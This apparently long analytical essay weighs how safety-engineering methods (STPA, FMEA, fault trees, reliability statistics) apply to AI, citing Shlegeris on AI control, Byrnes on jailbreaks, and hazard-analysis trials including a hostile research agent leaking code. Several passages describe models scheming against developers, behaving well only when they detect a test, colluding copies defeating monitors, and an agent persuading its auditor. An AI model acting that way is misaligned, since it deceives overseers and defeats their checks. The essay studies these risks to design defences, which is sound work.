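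AI companies have started to do what Achiam asked. According to another commenter on the essay, a large part of safety work on current models is writing a giant specification that covers what the model should do when somebody asks for a bioweapon, wants medical advice or asks whether it is conscious. The commenter said the specification grows as the models become more capable. Byrnes knows of such efforts and thinks they are a waste of time.

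He is too harsh if he means present-day models, which do mostly follow these documents. The documents show that developers can specify at least some of a general-purpose model's behaviour. But an aircraft maker verifies its product against the specification and rejects it if it falls short, whereas an AI company uses the specification mainly as a training target, which the model meets only approximately. Byrnes compares this to a car that is 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry, indoor track and might be 10 per cent reliable, or useless, in cold rain. His example for language models is jailbreaking, in which users get round a model's training with unusual prompts, and which no developer had managed to prevent despite years of work. This is a serious objection to trusting a trained model, but not to specifying its behaviour.

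### A system that may be working against its keepers

Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, the design of safety measures that would hold even if a model were trying to subvert them. In *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?* he reviews the fields that AI safety might learn from, and says safety engineers probably have the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. But he disagrees with colleagues who treat safety engineering as the closest analogy. He argues that accidents in engineered systems generally come from unexpected interactions among many parts that people designed and understand, while an AI deployment has few parts, and nobody understands the main one very well. He adds that safety engineering "mostly isn't adversarial", while many of the risks that worry him are adversarial.

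The first reason is the weaker one. Engineers have always had to deal with one component that they did not design and cannot open up, the human operator. Leveson's approach treats a pilot and an autopilot alike as controllers, and the analyst asks what would happen if either did the wrong thing, which does not require knowing why it would. The analysis does benefit from over a century of experience with pilots in general, whereas developers replace a frontier model within months.

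An intelligent adversary is more of a problem, as a fault tree shows. Suppose a disaster requires three barriers to fail at once. An engineer treats the failures as independent and multiplies their probabilities to estimate how rare the disaster is. But an adversary can wait until two barriers happen to be down and then attack the third. The tree is still right that all three barriers must fail, but multiplying the probabilities no longer gives the probability of the disaster.

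That affects some parts of the discipline much more than others. To find out how its AI could cause a loss, a company can ask what would happen if the AI deleted the backups, without deciding whether the cause would be malice, a misunderstanding or a bad instruction. Limiting access, requiring a second person's approval and investigating near misses also work against an opponent, though less well than against chance failures. The calculations are affected most, but Leveson distrusts those anyway.

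Other professions have long dealt with opponents. According to Shlegeris, the closest parallel is protection against insiders, employees who need access to a company's systems to do their jobs and might abuse it. One technique is to give engineers a narrow tool for routine repairs instead of full access to the machines. They can request more access in an emergency, and these requests are rare enough that a second engineer can approve every command, or the company can review each case at a weekly meeting. The same arrangement would suit an AI agent.

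A developer even has some advantages over an ordinary employer. In the talk *Control & Computer Security*, Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI special agent, described how national security organisations vet people before hiring them, monitor them afterwards and plan for incidents. He explained that testing people by tempting them runs into entrapment law and their constitutional rights. Developers can tempt an AI as often as they like. They can also record whatever an AI does, whereas employees can go home and talk to each other in private. However, Shlegeris thinks that developers know less about an AI's possible motives and strategies than employers know about those of their staff.

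Nuclear power also combines safety and security. The American nuclear regulator, in a rule Shlegeris quotes, requires power plants to withstand sabotage by a well-trained group that has automatic weapons, is willing to die and has help from a knowledgeable insider. Inspectors test this over two visits. In the first, they work through attacks on a mock-up of the plant. In the second, a mock force tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor while the plant's guards try to stop it. Safety engineers at a nuclear plant therefore work next to people whose whole job is adversarial.

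The rule also specifies the weapons, vehicles and inside help an attacker may have, so no plant has to withstand an army. AI developers could likewise state how capable an opponent their safeguards would stop. Shlegeris suggests testing whether a given model exceeds that level by training it to carry out a particular kind of sabotage and seeing how well it does. This would not help with the superintelligent machine that Yampolskiy and Fox feared, because it could think of attacks its makers had not tried. Defending against a defined opponent stops making sense at some level of capability between today's models and that machine, but neither safety nor security engineers can say which level.

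Shlegeris did not find security a complete substitute either. As far as he knows, people who defend against insiders use checklists, common sense and a bit of red-teaming to judge whether their measures are sufficient. The exception is adversarial risk analysis, which uses game theory and has helped to randomise security patrols at Los Angeles airport. However, it requires an opponent that is better understood than an AI. So AI developers can take many of their safeguards from security, but the habit of writing down why the safeguards should be enough comes from safety engineering. The AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case for controlling a hostile model already combines the two.

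Most of this objection disappears if AI systems turn out not to resist their makers, but some of it remains because some users will always try to misuse a model. If the systems do resist, it is the strongest of the four arguments against a straightforward transfer. Even then, it doesn't undermine most of what safety engineers do before they start calculating.

### What testing can show

The third argument applies the 3/*n* rule, used earlier for surveys, to tests. Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of doing something dangerous on every task. Its chance of passing *N* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. So *N* tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*.

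Ten million tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10 million. If customers then gave the model a billion tasks a day, it could fail 300 times a day even though the developer had reported the test results honestly.

Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. The usual target for an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail. Showing by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, that software meets the target would require running it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

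Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to the same conclusion at NASA at about the same time. They took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated that a single test unit would run for over 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the test would take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't help much. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug to under 0.001 after the sixth. But if that trend held, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and it would take about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

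This pattern is common in software testing because the bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system in which, between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total time on test rose nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They add that any repair may introduce a new fault, so only a long run without failures afterwards can restore confidence. AI developers who adjust a model each time red-teamers find a problem face the same diminishing returns. They may be worse off, because retraining can change any part of a model's behaviour, whereas a programmer can see which lines of code have changed.

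In one respect, though, AI is easier to test than an aircraft, because a developer can run a million copies of a model at once and get through three billion hours of testing in about four months. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten units of an expensive fault-tolerant computer. They allowed an exception for systems that seldom receive inputs but can be tested very fast. A system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. Many AI tasks also take only seconds. If a model does a billion tasks a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the upper bound on failures to one a day. At a hypothetical cent each, these tests would cost $30 million, which a company that spends billions on computing can afford.

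Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their argument after 20 years and noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The doubts had moved to whether anyone could trust the simulator and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each result was right. An autopilot's oracle can compare altitudes, but an oracle for three billion answers or pieces of code would almost have to be another AI. The 3/*N* bound would then cover only the failures that AI could recognise.

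The formula has other strict conditions, which Ladkin (2015) sets out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Testers must detect every failure, and each trial must start from a known state, with no memory of the previous one. A chatbot that begins each conversation afresh meets this second condition well enough, but an agent that works for days and keeps notes is more like Ladkin's example of an operating system. An operating system's sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down is so long that it has probably never occurred before and never will again, so a hundred million hours of running without failure establish surprisingly little about its reliability.

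Above all, the inputs during testing must have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Byrnes cites a difference between the two, called distribution shift, when he argues that developers cannot simply improve AGI by trial and error. He expects a world of millions of fast, cooperating AGIs to be so unlike any safe test that success in the test would be weak evidence of how they would behave. He compares relying on such a test to exploding a bomb a tenth of the size to find out whether the full-size bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

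Ordinary software has the problem too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one environment from results in another. Ladkin describes developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals at all. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

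It is hard to set an operational design domain for a general-purpose model, but testing it in every situation would be harder. Distribution shift is therefore a much stronger argument against broad releases than against engineering practice.

#### If the model can recognise a test

A model that can detect testing makes this problem worse, because the test itself becomes a different environment. Ladkin describes a similar problem in ordinary software. Some critical programs stop performing their normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. A customer who did not know about this combination could calculate an excellent reliability figure from ordinary operating records alone, then encounter the combination in service. The inputs in service would differ from the recorded ones at only that point.

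For a model, the special input could be any sign that the situation is real. Suppose the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and only one test in 1,000 is realistic enough to escape detection. Then only 10,000 of the ten million clean tests count, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000. At a billion tasks a day, that allows up to 300,000 daily failures. The developer could not correct for this without knowing which tests the model had failed to detect.

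Running more tests of the same kind would add little evidence of reliability. Observing the model in actual use avoids the problem of unrepresentative test inputs, but engineers would find failures only after they happen, and they would be most likely to miss the failures of a model that hides its behaviour. The possibility that a program behaves well only because it is being tested is nearly new with frontier AI, and engineers who certify ordinary software rarely have to consider it.

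#### Whether the limit separates AI from aviation

The rest of the statistical argument also applies to aircraft, which fly even though their software never passed a 340,000-year test. Littlewood and Strigini say they paraphrased the position behind aviation's software standard as being that regulators require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove it, and so some other, insufficient method will have to do. People accused them of caricature. IEC 61508 has a similar problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its top level even though it recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

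So confidence in an airliner has to come from something besides tests. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who has seen software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and has no other information, should put the chance that it will run for a further time *t* at *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 and only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. Someone who needs an even chance of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 must almost have believed, before testing began, that the software would run that long.

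Older branches of engineering have good reasons for such a belief. Designers use theories that have worked before, make small changes to trusted designs, keep things simple and add margins of strength. Littlewood and Strigini accept that all this works less well for software, where one wrong character can matter more than a large overload. It works even less well for frontier AI, because nobody designed the model's inner workings, each generation is a large step beyond the last, and there is no obvious equivalent of adding margins of strength.

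A developer's own record is a poor substitute. If all we know about a method is that it has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the formula Littlewood and Strigini use puts its chance of succeeding next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company that had released eight models without a disaster could therefore claim a 90% chance of releasing the ninth without one. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

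The statistical limit is therefore not a good reason to ignore safety engineers, who discovered it and have had to work within it. It is a stronger objection to companies that offer test results as their main evidence of safety. How much of the other evidence anyone could collect for a learned system is a separate question, and aviation regulators have found it difficult to collect even for much smaller learned systems.

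Some uses can tolerate a failure rate higher than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot might reduce the danger. Many uses of AI are similar, and a few thousand realistic tests could support a decision to release those systems. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that if the only available evidence is weaker than a system's worst failure calls for, releasing it becomes a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and nobody should pretend that technical evidence has settled it.

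### Checks that fail together

When no single component is reliable enough, engineers use several. AI developers do the same when they have one model check the work of another. If each of two checks misses one bad output in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. Common-cause failures, described earlier, violate that independence assumption. The beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 suggests for electronic equipment, estimates how much they raise the combined failure rate.

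In that model, a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components together. If a single check fails with probability *q*, the probability that two of them fail is

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

The first term is the probability that both fail from a shared cause, and the second is the probability that both happen to fail from separate causes. With *q* = 0.01 and a tenth of failures due to shared causes, the total is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about one in 925.

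| Share of failures in common (β) | Both of two checks miss | All three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,904 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the right-hand column, where the checks have a tenth of their failures in common, a third check lowers the chance that all of them fail from one in 925 to one in 999, and even a hundred checks could not bring it below one in 1,000. After the second check, money is better spent on reducing what the checks have in common.

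Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, tells analysts to look for shared causes by looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, procedures, operating staff and environment. Two pressure sensors can both miss a dangerous pressure because they share a pipe connection that has become blocked, or because somebody calibrated them both wrongly. Two copies of one model have identical software and the same training. If they read the same document, they also share an input, like the sensors on the blocked pipe. They are likely to be near the bottom row of the table for any failure that comes from what the model learned.

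Copies of a model would not make exactly the same errors, because models choose their words partly at random, so one copy may catch a slip that another made by chance. Some of the optimism about redundancy assumes errors of this kind. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who builds highly reliable distributed systems, wrote that if 99.9 per cent of an AI's copies were aligned, the task would be to make a reliable whole out of unreliable components, as institutions already do with people. This is right if copies become misaligned independently of one another.

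Shlegeris thinks the expertise probably would not carry over. Having a random colleague review each piece of code works in a company with very few spies, because a spy will rarely get another spy as reviewer. It is very unlikely that 90 per cent of a large company's employees are spies, but quite plausible that if a model schemes against its developer, every copy does. Random review by other copies would then be useless. An outsider who discovers a jailbreak can also use it on all the copies at once.

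Different models would do better, but less than one might hope. Aerospace engineers once had high hopes for having separate teams write software from the same specification and taking a vote among the versions. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, independently, a system that runs them every second has about one chance in 100 million of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

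John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average seven times in 10,000, and they failed together so much more often than independent programs would that Knight and Leveson could reject independence with 99 per cent confidence. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Separate versions did improve reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict. Rival companies' AI models may also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same public text.

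Developers could measure how much the two checks' failures overlap. Suppose a company runs both checks on 10,000 outputs that it knows to be bad. If each check misses 100, the company should find about one that both missed if the checks are independent, about 11 if a tenth of the failures are shared, and 100 if the checks are effectively the same. This experiment is inexpensive and is essentially the one Knight and Leveson did. However, the known bad outputs would not include failures that nobody has thought of. Butler and Finelli also warn that the test can be falsely reassuring for very rare failures, because two programs might fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts and still run for 100 years without anyone seeing a joint failure.

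Engineers address this by making the second safeguard as unlike the first as possible and claiming no more for either than the evidence supports. At the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, for example, the whole protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in ten million demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the requirement for the software-based primary system as only one in 1,000. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support that figure. The remaining factor of 10,000 presumably had to come from a different kind of equipment, and from good reasons to think that the two would not fail together.

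An AI developer could divide the burden in the same way. After an experiment like the one above, it might assign a modest figure to a second model that reads the first one's work. A spending limit in the bank's software, or the lack of a network connection, shares almost nothing with either model and can stop an action that both have approved. Such barriers are crude, and they protect only against harms that somebody anticipated.

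## Trials: hazard analysis applied to AI systems

Since 2021, a few groups have tried hazard analysis on AI systems, including a sepsis alarm, an insulin pump, image generators and a model that writes code. One researcher applied it on paper to an AI agent working inside a frontier company. The analysts found plausible hazards that a test of the model alone would probably have missed. They could not show how many of those hazards would have caused accidents, or how many others they had overlooked.

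### STPA on a hospital's drug orders

Most of the trials used STPA, Leveson's four-step method, which analysts repeat whenever the design changes. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads patients' records and drafts changes to their drug orders. A pharmacist approves, edits or rejects each draft, and no change reaches the ward without that approval.

The analyst first identifies losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, in this case a patient's injury or death. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are bad enough. One hazard here is that a patient's current order does not suit their present condition. The corresponding safety constraint is that every current order must suit the patient's present condition. The analyst leaves the AI out of the hazard because a wrong order is dangerous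 whoever wrote it. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the hospital can control, such as its staff, working rules and software settings. The model's training is outside the boundary because the hospital bought the model ready-made.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what controls what and the feedback each controller gets. A simple version has four controllers.

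| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set staffing and the rules for checking drafts | Monthly figures on delays and errors |
| AI assistant | Drafts a change to an order | Whether the pharmacist approved it |
| Pharmacist | Approves, edits or rejects the draft | The draft and the test results shown with it |
| Nurse | Gives the drug | The patient's condition |

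Each controller also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. The pharmacist rarely sees the patient, so this picture comes mostly from the screen.

The analyst then takes each control action and looks for circumstances that would make it unsafe. For a pharmacist approving a draft that halves the dose of an antibiotic, the four cases might be:

| Case | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
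| The pharmacist does not approve | The patient's kidneys are not clearing the drug, and the full dose continues |
| The pharmacist approves | The patient needs the full dose |
| The approval comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An old draft goes through after a newer one and replaces it |
| The change lasts too long or ends too soon | The half dose continues after the kidneys recover |

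Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Suppose a patient with a serious infection is badly dehydrated on Saturday, and a blood test shows that her kidneys are working poorly. The kidneys clear her antibiotic, so the assistant correctly drafts a half dose. Because of a weekend backlog, a pharmacist doesn't open the draft until Monday. By then fluids have restored the patient's kidney function, and a new test has confirmed it. The screen still shows Saturday's result, because its designers wanted pharmacists to see the evidence behind each draft. The pharmacist checks the half dose against that result, finds it correct and approves it. The nurse follows the order, and the patient gets half the dose she needs.

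No component failed. The assistant drafted the right dose for the data it had, the screen showed what its designers intended, and the pharmacist and the nurse followed their procedures. But the pharmacist's understanding of the patient's condition was two days old, and nothing in the system corrected it. The hospital could test the assistant on 10,000 old records and find no fault, because the draft was correct when the assistant wrote it on Saturday. A more accurate model would not have helped either.

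The analyst turns the scenario into safety requirements. For example, a draft must lapse when any result it relies on changes, and the approval screen must show the latest results. These controls need analysis too. A lapsed draft could leave a patient on the wrong dose, so the assistant must replace the draft and alert the pharmacist. The backlog was also dangerous over the weekend, when the patient was getting a full dose her kidneys could not clear. Urgent drafts therefore need a time limit, after which the system pages a doctor.

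An experienced ward pharmacist might have thought of all this without the method. The method helps because the analyst has to consider late approvals even if nobody in the room has seen one go wrong. But it prompts questions only about what is in the diagram. If doctors at this hospital sometimes change orders by telephone and nobody tells the analyst, the tables will look complete but omit those orders.

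### A sepsis alarm, an insulin pump and an image generator

The hospital example is invented, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed two real medical systems and one creative one in *From Silos to Systems*. They chose very different kinds of AI to see whether STPA would need changes.

| System | Kind of AI | Who acts on the output | Information from | Losses listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for sepsis in premature babies, Netherlands | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | A doctor | A meeting with the developers and a published paper | 4 |
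| Insulin dosing for an artificial pancreas, Canada | Reinforcement learning | The device itself | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months | 4 |
| Image generators for drawing storyboards | Generative model | An artist | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | 6 |

Only two of the 14 losses concerned death or injury. Seven concerned performance, such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and five were social, such as lost privacy or creativity. Leveson's broad definition of a loss covers all of these, though an aircraft engineer might not consider them all safety problems.

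The sepsis alarm provides the clearest example of a hazard that a model test would miss. The alarm warns doctors that a baby may be developing sepsis so they can order a blood test early. Rismani and colleagues found that a doctor who trusts the alarm too much, or misreads it, could make the wrong diagnosis. The alarm could do well in an audit of its accuracy or fairness and still pose this hazard. They also noticed that the alarm's role depends on hospital rules. If doctors may ignore it, it only gives advice, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it in effect controls them. The hospital's drug assistant could change roles in the same way if managers set a tight target for clearing drafts.

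The researchers found that the step on unsafe control actions needed little change for AI, but the choice of losses and boundaries needed more. For the image generators, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They drew it instead around the production and sharing of a particular output, such as a storyboard, where an artist chooses the prompt and decides whether to publish. This makes a general-purpose model manageable to analyze, but only one use at a time.

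They also added a kind of loss scenario that analysts of conventional systems seldom consider, in which the system gains abilities after the analysis. Retraining, an update or a new group of users can make the safeguards inadequate even though nothing has broken. This is probably the most useful addition for frontier models, since developers replace them often.

One author led all three analyses and the others reviewed them. The team checked the hazards against published research and with experts. Two of the three systems were still in development, so they had no accident record to compare with the predictions. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and recommend that several analysts compare their lists. None of the three systems was an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own across different tools.

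#### Two methods on the same image generators

An earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), allows a rough comparison of methods because it applied both STPA and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to image generators. With each method, the team examined how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the generator with other models in a product, and how artists use the result. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total. The team had first gathered information from 15 artists and eight people who develop or evaluate such models.

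FMEA produced a list of possible failures, each with a "risk priority number". Analysts score a failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Very different failures can get the same number. A rare but deadly failure might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, and a common nuisance 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. STPA produced a list of unsafe control actions, with a safety requirement for each. Rismani and her co-authors later judged that STPA gave a more structured search and was better at finding hazards that come from the way a company organises its work.

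That judgement is weak evidence for STPA, because the same person led all the analyses and could carry ideas from one to the next. Rismani and colleagues also describe the work as illustrative rather than a full analysis with either method. It is more useful for the wider dispute that they found hazards without detailed knowledge of the model, though they still needed to know about the people and products around it. This partly answers the objection that safety engineers need to know how a system works.

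### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI tried hazard analysis as early as 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on its code-writing model Codex, includes a hazard analysis and cites Leveson. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf et al., 2022) then described the method. Heidy Khlaaf, who later criticised AI researchers' use of borrowed engineering terms, did this work while at OpenAI. Her four co-authors, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, all listed OpenAI as their employer. Achiam is the researcher who complained that almost nobody in alignment wanted to write a specification.

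The team tested Codex before looking for hazards, because a traditional risk assessment assumes that engineers already know what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody knew this about Codex. In the tests, it could handle relationships among two or three variables in a program but struggled with four or more. It could not design anything as large as an aircraft's software.

The team then considered six sources of hazard: applications, alignment, design and implementation, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. They graded each hazard for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and for probability, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combined grade determines who may accept the risk. They published three hazards as examples:

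| Hazard | Grade before controls | Some proposed controls | Grade after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps people build dangerous systems that once needed a state's resources | 1E: acceptable with management review | Limits on how much users can generate | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| The model writes code that treats groups of people unfairly | 2B: unacceptable | Rules on use, blocked outputs, better training data | 2C: senior managers must accept or reject |
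| The model adds more bugs to code that already has some | 2B: unacceptable | Security scanning, further training, documentation | 2C: senior managers must accept or reject |

The last hazard appears when a programmer makes a subtle mistake and the model then writes similarly flawed code, so it would not show up in a test that used only clean programming problems. The team also worried that programmers would rely on the model too much and stop noticing safety problems, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel".

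The first row shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. The team rated the hazard improbable because Codex could write only short, tightly specified pieces of code, though they planned to keep evaluating its abilities. Coding models can now do far more. The change from 1E to 3E is harder to defend, because limiting use might make dangerous help slower or rarer but would not obviously make a weapon less deadly. The change also had no practical effect, since both grades lead to the same decision.

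Khlaaf and colleagues did not publish the full list of hazards, for lack of space, so outsiders cannot judge how complete it was. They estimated the probabilities using judgement informed by their tests, because measured rates were not always available. But the framework has logged hazards, proposed controls, and a rule about who must accept the remaining risk, which critics say AI companies lack. The framework weakens the claim that frontier companies never tried the profession's methods, though one example from 2022 does not show that they kept using them.

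### An AI agent inside a frontier company

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that a safety case can provide high assurance only if its writers identified the hazards systematically. Readers can't be more confident in its conclusion than they are that its list of hazards has no serious gaps. Mylius found mentions of workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in company frameworks, but no description of a systematic method.

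The argument shows that high assurance requires a systematic search, but not that such a search is enough. Experts in an informal workshop might produce a better list of hazards than a novice with a complete set of tables, but an outsider who has to trust the list can see where its author looked only in the novice's case. Mylius accepts that systematic methods other than STPA might also work.

Mylius tried the method on a scenario from the UK AI Security Institute's sketch of a safety case for controlling a model that might be hostile. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent for internal research, is not sure it can trust the agent, and wants to prevent it from leaking confidential code. Other models, automatic checks and a human auditor monitor the agent. The analysis covers the agent's use but not earlier testing.

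It lists six losses and refers to 18 hazards. There are at least 24 control actions, which gives at least 96 combinations to consider (24 × 4). Mylius followed one hazard to one loss and developed loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions. These had several kinds of cause:

- organisational: security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers object;
- operational: pressure to finish a project conflicts with the security rules;
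- human: the auditor is open to persuasion;
- technical: a bug makes a reset of the agent's memory ineffective;
- feedback: nobody checks that the reset worked.

The shutdown scenario most resembles the hospital example. The company's safeguards detect a leak in progress, and the company would get a perfect score on a test of leak detection. But the team responsible delays the shutdown because important research is unfinished and competitors are close behind. Team members tell themselves that extra monitoring will be enough, and the code gets out.

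The exercise also bears on Buck Shlegeris's objection that safety engineering mostly isn't adversarial. Mylius treated an agent trying to influence the auditor as one more way an approval could go wrong, and didn't need to adjust STPA to cover it.

The exercise is limited evidence that STPA beats current practice. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a longer search by any method would probably have added something. Mylius chose the four unsafe actions to illustrate a range of causes and did not claim they were the most important. The exercise did not use a live system or involve company staff, who could have said which scenarios they already knew about. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, using information from its developers, and says the company should record what the trial costs.

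#### What it would cost

The best figure for the labor STPA requires comes from outside AI. Google tried the method on the reliability of one of its services, with two engineers working part-time for five months. That is less than ten months of one person's work, which a frontier company could easily spare. According to an account of the pilot quoted by Mylius, the engineers found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that number is an estimate made in hindsight by people with an interest in the result, and it concerns reliability rather than safety.

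Mylius suggests that a company start with one or two people and one threat. Someone already working in system safety could learn enough STPA in a few weeks, but the paper gives no estimate for a machine-learning researcher with no system safety background. Companies could also hire outside experts or send staff on courses.

Language models might do some of the work, since STPA breaks the search into many small, similar questions. Mylius cites other researchers who think that using language models to write safety arguments should count as experimental until someone validates it. Using a model to analyse a system built on that same model would also bring back the problem of common-cause failure.

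Other objections are that the process is too slow for a fast-moving company and that its results are subjective. Mylius replies that a team can limit the analysis to the losses that worry it most, and that expert judgement may be the best available method for severe risks with little data. The reply about speed is stronger. A company could check how much subjectivity affects the results by having two teams analyse the same system and comparing their findings.

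### Why AI teams seldom do it

Interviews with people in the industry suggest that they like the idea of hazard analysis but have little time to do it. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies between June and August 2022, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. The interviewers described FMEA and STPA and asked how these methods might apply.

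Many practitioners liked the structure the methods would bring to their work, which often depended on improvised reviews. Some found FMEA familiar but too focused on components. They liked that STPA starts from the people who could lose something, but expected it to need more training and more cooperation between teams. They were interested in STPA only if they could see concrete evidence that it worked.

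Two of their doubts are especially relevant to frontier AI. Some asked how either method could work for a language model or image generator that has many applications or no defined one. Another said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA's second step requires. A product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person" and change their incentives before their engineers would do such work. This supports the claim that the expertise is scarce, although it is one manager's opinion and predates most current safety teams.

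The interviews recorded first impressions, mostly within an hour, and left participants too little time to comment properly on loss scenarios. The companies' engineers might also have been less enthusiastic than people whose job was already to look for harms.

In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked what teams did in practice. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight, for 30 minutes each. The low number may reflect caution about taking part, since two of the eight wanted to see the questions in advance to get approval to answer them. According to the interviews, organisations sometimes avoid looking for hazards because a company that has written down a danger is easier to blame for it.

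Only one of the eight participants described a formal, tracked process in their company, and even there it was hard to keep up with development. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it. A participant who had designed a new method said their company appreciated it but found it too complicated for the schedule. Another said each review had to begin again as soon as it was finished because the product had changed. A university instructor taught fault trees to software students but saw no sign that they used them afterwards.

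Some of the obstacles were social. One team left a designer out of its hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that colleagues withheld details from the safety team because they did not consider the team technical enough. Hiring a safety engineer would not solve either problem, and colleagues might exclude the engineer too.

Formal hazard analysis was used mainly in industries where regulators require it, such as aerospace and finance. This fits Leveson's missile-silo story and the argument that safety depends on institutions. If that argument is right, better software and shorter training courses would help a little, but making hazard analysis compulsory would help much more. Martelaro and colleagues, who design tools, put more hope in tools that suit the way AI teams already work. The eight interviews are too few to show which view is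 right.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compared trained safety engineers with AI researchers on the same system, or hazard analysis with red-teaming. None built a fault tree or a full probabilistic risk assessment for a language-model agent. The closest any came to either was the Codex team's probability grades and the likelihood scores in FMEA.

If safety engineers using STPA found more hazards than AI researchers using red-teaming, nobody could tell whether their training or their method made the difference. A trial that separates the two needs four groups, with safety engineers and AI researchers each split between hazard analysis and red-teaming. Every group should get the same version of the same product, the same documents, the same access to its developers and the same number of hours. Each group needs several teams, because analysts vary.

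Judges who do not know which team wrote which list should merge the duplicates, then decide which hazards are credible, how severe they are and whether the developer already knew about them. Counting hazards would not be enough, since a team could win by listing everything that came to mind. The judges would also need a rule, fixed in advance, for comparing the two methods' evidence, because a red team can demonstrate that a model does something harmful, while an analyst predicts that the whole system could cause harm.

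The hardest part is knowing how many hazards there were to find. The organisers could plant some, for example by giving two departments contradictory instructions, and count how many each team found. They could also estimate the total from the overlap between independent teams, as biologists estimate populations by marking and recapturing animals. If one team finds *a* hazards, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if the teams find 20 and 15 hazards, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

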